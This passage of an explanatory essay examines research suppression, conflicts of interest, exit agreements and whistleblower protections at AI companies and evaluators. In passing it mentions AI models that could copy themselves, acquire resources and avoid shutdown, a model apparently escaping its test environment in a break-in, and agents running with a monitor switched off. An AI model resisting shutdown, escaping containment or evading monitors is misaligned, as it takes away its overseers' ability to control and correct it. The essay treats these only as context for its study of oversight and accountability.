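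Dean may have been right that the paper treated some recent research too briefly, though it had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias. But the conference's reviewers could have dealt with any gaps. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If the aim was to improve the paper, it was also strange to keep the comments secret and order a retraction. The authors published it in March 2021 anyway, which would have been harder if all of them had worked for Google.

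Companies have good reasons to read their researchers' papers before publication, since a draft may reveal trade secrets or customers' data. In 2020 Google went further. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reports that a new review required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects, and that in at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The subjects included bias in Google's own services, self-driving cars and systems that recommend content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). A manager who asked for a positive tone also said the authors shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Google explained in guidance quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Asked AI Researchers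 To Strike Positive Tone* that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

When a company reviews a researcher's paper, a lawyer may remove a customer's name to protect the customer, while a publicist may soften a finding in a way that protects the company but harms the reader. If both happen in the same review, an outsider can't tell which changes served which purpose, and after a few such reviews the researcher may stop proposing awkward projects. NDTV reported in 2021 that Dean promised, after an internal investigation, to clarify how Google approves papers.

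### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI

There is less evidence about the case of Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Unnamed sources told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred good news, and that at least one other economist had left.

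OpenAI denies suppressing research and says its economic work has grown since it hired its first chief economist in 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also "an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. This could mean that OpenAI should help the people its products put out of work, or that researchers should consider the company's interests before they publish. Presumably some researchers took it the second way.

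Nobody has made public a paper that OpenAI blocked. In the month Cunningham left, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, which ranked a model from Anthropic above OpenAI's own. So the company does sometimes publish unflattering results, though a report that AI can do professional work is also good advertising for companies that sell AI. A year earlier, Miles Brundage, who led the team that then included the economists, said he was leaving partly to have more freedom to publish. But in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he also called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work. The two departures are consistent with a real problem but don't show how large it is.

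Cunningham now works at METR, where he may feel pressure to agree with his new colleagues. People also move the other way. KQ2 reports that Henry Williams and David Oks, activists who once campaigned against corporate power, have joined OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. They may simply have changed their minds.

In June 2026 OpenAI publicly offered outside economists $25,000 each, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to data on how people use its products (OpenAI, 2026). The first question on its list was which occupations AI would displace or help, which is some evidence that the company doesn't avoid the subject. Researchers control the design and analysis of their studies, but OpenAI reviews the work before publication for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three criteria are checkable, but OpenAI could use "context" to justify almost any change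 that makes a result look less alarming.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. It began around 2010 with a strong interest in global health, and many members later concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was more urgent. Its donors, career advisers and student groups brought a large share of today's AI safety researchers into the field.

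Critics say this has produced a closed community. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleges that effective altruists used the Hugging Face break-in, an open letter from company staff and Jacob Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown they had already planned. Much of its evidence consists of marriages, shared houses, former jobs and accounts on the movement's online forum. For example, it notes that METR's founder started an effective altruism society as a student, and that all three people who wrote the METR and Redwood review of the break-in had worked for or helped to run groups linked to the movement. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes much the same charge as Kevin Bass, that evaluators, donors and subsidised journalists reinforce one another.

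These connections are mostly real, and together with METR staff's friendships at the companies, they make it likely that many people in the field share blind spots. But they are weak evidence of a plan. Anyone can open a forum account, for example. The Review finds it suspicious that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his own announcement, but newspapers often arrange with the subject when an interview will be published. Some of the other charges have nothing to do with AI, such as the Foundation's complaint that METR's chief executive has favoured open borders.

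Better evidence comes from insiders. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk at British universities, published a paper criticising the field's methods. Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly because criticism might reduce the funding available to everyone, and that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. Ideological capture would produce this sort of pressure, though this is one person's account.

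Defenders of the movement reply that people can agree because they have seen the same evidence, as lung specialists do about cigarettes, and not because of groupthink. The eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became alarmed after long careers outside the movement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at 5 per cent. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has taken money from the movement's donors, but most respondents presumably had not.

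People who study the arguments about AI risk don't all come to agree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in AI risk gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world affairs, gave 0.38 per cent after debating the question with them. The superforecasters had access to the same evidence, so it can't fully explain why the specialists were more concerned. Perhaps specialists understand the evidence better, or perhaps people who already expect catastrophe are more likely to specialise in AI risk.

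The same questions apply to people who want AI to develop quickly. They too have a movement, effective accelerationism, with its own slogans, heroes and online following. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is written as a series of beliefs, and it calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, "a form of murder". Someone who said at an accelerationist party that a new model seemed too dangerous to release would probably get a cool reception. Andreessen's firm has also invested heavily in AI, so his beliefs and his financial interests both favour fast development.

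One could just as easily draw a chart of connections for this side. Peter Thiel, whose venture capital fund has invested in OpenAI, co-founded The Stanford Review in 1987. We can't judge the accuracy of the Review's article, or of the forum accounts, from such connections.

### Is a belief a conflict of interest?

Bero and Grundy (2016) argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that researchers' convictions, training and experience are not conflicts of interest. Every researcher has these, and if all of them counted, the term would no longer identify anything an institution could manage. Bero and Grundy propose three tests for a conflict of interest: a person can in principle get rid of it, it biases judgement in a consistent direction, and its influence can spread well beyond one person. Company shares meet all three. Barnes, METR's founder, sold her OpenAI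 shares to reduce any conflict with METR's work, but she could not have got rid of her opinions about AI in the same way.

They also warn that rules excluding people for their beliefs can be abused. They cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration excluded from advisory committees for "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone for supporting a product. A similar rule for AI could remove everyone who had published a warning but keep people who had published reassurances, which tend to look neutral.

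Other scholars think beliefs can distort judgement as much as money does. *Beyond Money*, an article on doctors who refuse treatments on moral grounds, suggests that moral interests may be stronger than financial ones, because a person's self-respect and standing among like-minded colleagues depend on them. Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, give the example of William McBride, the obstetrician who discovered that thalidomide caused birth defects. He was so sure that another drug did the same that he falsified data to prove it. They also cite studies in which reviewers were biased against results that contradicted their own views. But they call the evidence limited, because it comes mainly from a few observational studies of uneven quality, and researchers have rarely replicated the results.

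Bero and Grundy's second test seems weaker than the others. They say we can't predict which way beliefs will bias someone, because a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a debate. That is true of ambition in general, but a particular belief biases people in a predictable direction. An analyst convinced that AI will kill everyone will tend to overstate the risk, and a committed accelerationist will tend to understate it. A movement with donors, jobs and publications can also spread a view far beyond one person.

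It therefore makes sense to separate a belief from a position that depends on it. Running an organisation that would close if AI turned out to be safe is a conflict of interest, and so is reviewing a close friend's work, but simply thinking that AI is dangerous is not. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships can create conflicts. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for doctors, defines conflicts more broadly. Its code, reproduced in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, covers posts in advocacy groups and clear public statements of opinion that people could reasonably see as prejudicial. Applied to AI, the rule on public statements would disqualify almost anyone who had said anything useful about the subject.

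### Scoring dated forecasts

If an analyst says in advance what will happen and by when, others can later see whether her loyalties skewed her judgement. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalises false confidence heavily. Someone who gives 90 per cent to an event that never happens scores 0.81, while someone who gives it 60 per cent scores 0.36.

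There is good evidence that this sort of discipline helps with short-term questions. In a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, brief training in probability and working in teams each made forecasters more accurate. In their research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, but tend to say what the audience wants to hear when they know what that is.

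In early 2026, the AI Futures Project scored part of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It found that most of its qualitative predictions were on track, but that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace during 2025. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best model scored about 75 per cent. The group deserves credit for publishing a result that showed it had been too aggressive. Few of its critics have made predictions specific enough to grade, and Andreessen's manifesto gives no dates. But the group chose the predictions, measures and graders itself, and an outside scorer would be more convincing.

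The grades are also of little use in judging the part of the scenario people argue over, because somebody could predict coding scores perfectly and be quite wrong about whether AI will escape human control. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the early predictions from its 2022 tournament, it found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. But the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on near-term questions and concern about long-term catastrophe, so it could not tell from the scores which group had better judgement about extinction.

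### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count as evidence for each side. The method has sometimes worked very well. Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth had published conflicting findings on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. With Barbara Mellers as referee, they reanalysed the data and found that happiness levels off only for the unhappiest people.

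The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI risk in 2023 and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 22 people, divided into a concerned camp and a sceptical one. The concerned camp were specialists, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and their median was 0.12 per cent. Over several weeks the two camps read and discussed each other's arguments, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

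Neither side changed its view much. One of the best questions the study found for narrowing the disagreement was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, the answer was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. The study found little sign that the sceptics had failed to engage with the arguments. The two sides differed more about what happens over the long run and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs.

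When the question covered a thousand years and a broader set of harms, including major falls in population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 40 per cent for the concerned camp and 30 per cent for the sceptics. So the sceptics also thought AI posed a serious risk. The two camps disagreed mostly about speed and about extinction in particular, which is easy to miss in a public argument.

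The study had only 22 participants, so it can't show how all experts would behave. But it is hard to call it biased towards the worried side. Although Coefficient Giving provides most of the institute's funding, according to The Stanford Review, the study gave the sceptics equal space and reported that the specialists had failed to persuade them.

### Mixed funding, recusal, dissent and outside review

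An organisation with several donors loses less of its funding if it annoys one of them. I know of no study that tests whether this changes what its analysts conclude about AI. The donors also need to hold different opinions. A group funded by Moskovitz, Tallinn and a dozen smaller donors who all fear an AI catastrophe could survive losing any one of them, but not if it stopped believing in the catastrophe and they all left.

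Recusal works best for narrow ties. An evaluator whose husband works on a model should not assess that model. Cochrane uses partial recusal for intellectual interests in its medical reviews. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues explain that an author who helped to run a trial can't decide whether a review includes it or how reliable it is, but can work on the rest of the review. An AI evaluator who designed a test could likewise leave the grading to a colleague. There is little direct evidence that this kind of recusal makes reviews more accurate, and the American drug committees show how a broader rule can shift a panel's balance.

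When analysts publish their dissent, readers can check the disputed claims. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues describe a trial that compared stents with heart surgery. After five years, more patients had died in the stent group, but the manuscript played this down, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned. A surgeon has his own professional loyalty, but the dispute drew attention to the deaths, and a European surgeons' association withdrew its support from joint treatment guidelines. An AI evaluator could print a signed minority opinion beside its main finding, so that a dissenting analyst would not have to resign to be heard.

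A funder can also pay for dissent. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay competition on AI risk and gave its two first prizes to essays that challenged common views in the safety movement. One argued that investors in financial markets do not expect transformative AI soon, and the other attacked an influential argument for sudden catastrophe. A prize like this makes disagreement less risky for later critics, though it doesn't prove that the funder changed its mind.

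How well outside review counters an analyst's loyalty depends on who the reviewers are. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results. Reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their theoretical views. If an AI safety paper goes only to people in the safety movement, or an accelerationist paper only to accelerationists, review may make the author more confident without making her more accurate. Bero and Grundy recommend choosing panels with contrasting opinions and asking each member to state her views in writing. For a report on AI risk, that would mean finding at least one competent reviewer who expects to disagree with it, and publishing her comments.

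## What keeps people inside AI companies from speaking?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and then criticised it could lose most of their savings. Analysts who publish dissenting comments on reports about AI risk may annoy their colleagues but seldom face such a loss.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

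Severance agreements often include a promise not to criticise the employer, usually in exchange for extra money. OpenAI instead asked departing staff to make that promise in order to keep what they had already earned. Staff held units that entitled them to a share of profits, and the holding company behind the units had very wide power under its own documents to take them back. Under a separation letter, anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to a Vox report that mhlakhani (2024) excerpts. In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to decide. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", as Business Insider reports.

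Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign the terms. He had worked on OpenAI's governance team and left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. The New York Times put his equity at about $1.7 million, while other accounts put it at nearly $2 million. The estimates may differ because the units had no market price. He said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he could discuss the terms in public, unlike people who had accepted them.

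Sam Altman apologised the day after the Vox story. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Vox then obtained more documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them as a sign that Altman did know, because he had signed the holding company's papers in April 2023. This doesn't prove that he lied, since a busy chief executive might sign such papers without studying every clause. It is harder to believe that nobody senior knew, because Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter, which stated the condition plainly. That OpenAI never took back anyone's equity is not very reassuring, because the threat alone could have kept former employees quiet.

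OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Few former employees had criticised OpenAI in public before then, but this is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, news broke that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* dates their letter to 1 July. They invoked Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower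 Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), their lawyer said that the agreements prohibited staff from communicating with the SEC about violations and made them waive any right to the rewards it pays informants. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, argued that the contracts also kept concerns about AI safety from federal regulators.

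The SEC can enforce this rule without showing that a contract silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although the SEC knew of no employee who had kept quiet because of the statement. It has also applied the rule to private companies such as Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. Fines of that size would be small for OpenAI, but these cases suggest that the complaint had a sound legal basis if it described the contracts correctly.

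OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already dropped the non-disparagement terms. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley cited the whistleblowers' letter in his own letter to Altman, and wrote that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators (Grassley, 2024). The SEC does not appear to have announced any action since. Even a successful complaint would have done little for safety researchers, because the rule protects reports of securities violations. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous would have to connect the danger to something the company had told investors.

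### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, according to VentureBeat, and the four still there signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed it (SiliconANGLE, *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks*, 2024).

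The letter asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish critics by withholding vested pay. Companies have done more to meet this request than the letter's others. OpenAI had just withdrawn its exit agreement, and Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements the following month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But the Index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025, at Meta's request, an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, to stop promoting her memoir criticising the company.

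The signatories also wanted a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which it says it introduced in April 2024. OpenAI's own compliance team runs the hotline, so it meets only part of the request.

The other two requests were more ambitious. One was that companies let staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with boards and regulators, as long as the staff protected trade secrets. The other was that companies not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after every other route had failed.

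William Saunders, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter after leaving OpenAI, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* why the signatories treated trade secrets separately from other confidential information. He defines a trade secret as information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. Confidential information is anything the company has not made public, including internal discussions. An engineer who reveals that her company skipped a safety test would break a confidentiality agreement without giving a rival anything useful. A company could fairly reply that the line is often less clear, and that an employee may not realise that details of a failed safeguard would help an attacker. That is a good reason to give employees an outside expert to consult, which the letter also requested.

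OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment. No frontier developer appears to have adopted all four requests. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53, which includes some whistleblower protections.

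### Shares, visas and future jobs

A company can make speaking out very expensive without any special contract. Employees usually earn their equity over several years and lose the unvested part when they leave. Based on the pay figures Ganz and Koch cite, a typical Anthropic engineer who lost her job halfway through a four-year grant would forfeit roughly $490,000 to $634,000 in equity, valued at the grant date.

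The loss is much larger if the company has grown. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, so someone who joined on the earlier date would still have had most of her grant to earn when it was worth several times as much. The prospect of a stock market listing gives her a strong reason to stay quiet until she can sell, even if her concern is about a model that the company will release next month.

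Foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer have another reason to keep quiet. Someone in the United States on an H-1B skilled-worker visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 37 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 were originally from the United States, judging by where they took their first degree. Many of the others will since have gained permanent residence, so the share who depend on an employer's sponsorship is smaller than the remaining 63 per cent.

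Blacklisting is less well documented. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their managers know one another, so an employee might reasonably fear that a reputation for disloyalty would follow her. A company that rejected her for this reason probably wouldn't tell her. Kokotajlo and Timnit Gebru both went on to lead their own organisations, but people who spoke up and then struggled to find work are less likely to become well known.

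Many people who are worried also don't know whether the problem is serious. A researcher may notice that a monitor misses some of what an agent does, but not know whether another team has a second monitor. If her colleagues seem calm, she may decide that they know something she doesn't. Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated this effect in 1968 by letting smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Staff at an AI company have more time to think than the participants did, but they also have colleagues whose expertise they respect.

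### What staff say about reporting channels

It is hard to tell how common these fears are. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Its research also suggests some staff suspect a report would be useless, or even a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". At least one former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training.

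AIWI's summary gives no sample size, so "a large share" could mean six people out of ten or 60 out of 100. The participants may also be atypical, since people with a grievance have more reason to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers, while the most frightened may avoid it. AIWI also campaigns for companies to improve their policies, which gives it a secondary interest in finding that current policies work badly.

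AIWI has since developed a staff survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. AIWI says it records no IP addresses and keeps contact details separate from the answers, which should make people more willing to respond. But it does not appear to have published any results, and it can't draw a random sample without a company's staff list, though the companies could easily do so themselves. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70 per cent of staff should agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No frontier developer seems to have published a comparable figure.

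At least one company objected to outsiders raising the subject. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. AIWI has not named the company.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" that allowed sexual conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy, opposed it. The Wall Street Journal reported that she worried about harm to users and doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

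OpenAI said it fired Beiermeister for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her contributions and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Both accounts fit the public facts. She lost her job about three months after the announcement, which looks suspicious. But objecting to risky products was part of her job as head of product policy, so almost any dismissal would have come soon after an objection.

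To choose between the accounts, an outsider would want to know when the colleague complained, who decided to dismiss the manager, and what they thought of her objections to adult mode. The outsider would also want to know how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of similar conduct, and whether other opponents of adult mode had kept their jobs. OpenAI holds nearly all of this information, and the colleague's privacy is a legitimate reason not to publish it. Even all of it might not settle the matter, since a company can receive a genuine complaint and pursue it more eagerly because the accused has been a nuisance. Statutes differ in how they treat such mixed motives.

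OpenAI has had other disputes of this kind. It said it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking. He says the company told him a major reason was a memo about weak security that he had shared with the board. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak likewise dispute the company's reasons for dismissing them in autumn 2026. Several contested cases are more worrying than one, though OpenAI is a large employer that journalists watch closely.

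Subtler forms of retaliation are even harder to prove. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits demotion, isolation and harassment, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The exclusion is necessary because managers must still be able to give bad reviews to people who have raised concerns, but it also makes it easy for an irritated manager to pass off retaliation as a bad review.

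### The companies' own reporting policies

OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies on reporting safety concerns. Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies. Most of what is known about Meta's and xAI's policies comes from the companies' answers to surveys. The table draws on OpenAI's policy, the Index, and the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which collects survey answers from four of the companies.

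| Company | Who may report | To whom, inside the company or on its behalf | Anonymity | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, interns and contractors; former staff where EU law requires it | Managers, HR, legal, compliance or a hotline | Yes, with two-way messages | None described |
| Anthropic | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Several channels, including an outside service | Yes, with two-way messages | None found |
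| Google DeepMind | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Board, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | Yes | Partial |
| Meta | Broad coverage, including former staff | Several channels, including a hotline | Yes, under a planned procedure for AI risks | None found |
| xAI | Little detail available | Managers, HR or legal | Yes, but with no stated technical protection | None found |

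The Future of Life Institute scores the companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences between the top three mean very little. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although according to its policy, the compliance team can exchange messages with a whistleblower through the Integrity Line without learning their identity. OpenAI would score about 5.6 with full marks on that item. Google's score depends partly on survey answers about documents that outsiders can't read. AIWI notes that an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands placed Google among the bottom three.

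AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice. The policy is clear about misconduct such as fraud or harassment. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, an investigator interviews those involved, and the person who made the report normally hears back within 30 days.

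Safety concerns get a weaker process. The compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but under the policy this is not a formal investigation. If an engineer reports that her company is about to release a model with an inadequate safeguard, the team could close the case after finding that the responsible executives knew about the weakness and chose to go ahead.

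OpenAI's staff may also go straight to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company. The policy does not list third-party evaluators among these authorities, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It therefore gives little protection to people in the position that Balesni and Korbak describe. OpenAI scores zero in the Index for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google get full marks.

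Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). An employee who thought those rules were too weak might have to use another channel. The Index also found no separate route for complaints about Anthropic's senior executives, though OpenAI and Google both have one. xAI's policy explicitly covers only violations of law, according to the company's 2025 survey answers, so it would miss many of the dangers AI staff worry about.

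None of the five companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. By contrast, 54 per cent of companies in a 2024 Dutch study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, because a company that receives two a year may have few problems or staff who are afraid to report them. It would be more useful to know how many people reported retaliation and how many had left the company within a year of making a report.

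### Advice and legal support from outside

AIWI tries to help people before they decide whether to report anything. Through its Third Opinion service, an employee can ask an anonymous question about a concern without revealing confidential information, and AIWI finds independent experts to answer it. For example, she might ask whether a careful developer would let hundreds of agents run overnight with a particular monitor switched off. The experts' answer can reassure her that this is normal or give her a better reason to act.

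The service addresses the doubt that keeps many people quiet, but the experts can judge only what she tells them. If she leaves out the details that would identify her company, their answer may be too general to be useful. If she includes them, and only five people know about the monitor, her employer could work out who asked. Lawyers can usually keep what a client tells them confidential, even in court, but a question she sends to technical experts on her own may not have that protection. Some people would be safer seeing a lawyer first.

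AIWI also refers people to lawyers and to funds that help with their costs. One such fund is the AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund at LASST, a legal nonprofit whose own attorneys give free advice. Another partner, Whistleblower Aid, has represented people from Facebook and Twitter, and AIWI says about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases involve technology companies. These groups can consult AIWI's experts when a case depends on a technical question.

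According to AIWI, the funds decide case by case whether to give a grant and how much. An employee therefore can't count on the money when she decides whether to speak. The grants cover legal costs, so an employee who lost her job would still lose her unvested shares, and a foreign employee would still need a new visa sponsor.

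## Which laws protect an AI whistleblower, and whom do they leave out?

Whether the law protects an AI whistleblower depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. Congress has usually protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the current AI bill in a line of such laws that includes one for nuclear energy in 1978. AI does not have one yet, so staff at AI companies rely on state law, federal securities law and, in Europe, an EU directive. These give a developer's own safety engineers some protection, but outside evaluators in the United States almost none.

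### The five parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law specifies whom it covers, what they may report, whom they may tell, who has to prove what in court, and what a successful whistleblower receives. A whistleblower generally has to meet all of the first three conditions to be protected. For example, a contractor with documents proving a crime is not protected by a law that covers only employees. An employee who takes the same documents to a newspaper is also unprotected if the law covers only reports to managers and officials.

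A law that looks strong can fail to protect people if its terms are defined narrowly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, protects people who report fraud at publicly listed companies. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a complaint by two senators who had written the law's whistleblower provision. They said that the Department of Labor's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for an unlisted subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010 to cover employees of such subsidiaries.

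The burden of proof matters most when an employer may have had more than one motive. Suppose an engineer reports a fault in March and loses her job in May after a poor review. Under the test in several American statutes, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without this second step, she would have to prove her whole case herself, even though the company would hold most of the evidence.

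### Dangers that are still legal

California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public health or safety, but only those made by government employees.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who had noticed before the Hugging Face break-in that a model might get out of its test environment, and had warned a government body. They think it unclear whether any current law would have protected her. Breaking into another company's computers may well be illegal, but leaving a hole in one's own test environment usually isn't, so an employee could be safer reporting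 the break-in afterwards than trying to prevent it.

One argument for protecting only reports of suspected violations is that judges know how to decide whether someone reasonably believed a company had broken a rule, whereas "danger" could cover almost anything an anxious employee dislikes. Lawmakers who accept this argument can still help AI staff by creating new legal duties, so that more kinds of dangerous conduct count as violations. California did this in 2025, and also let some employees report dangers without alleging a violation.

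### California's SB 53

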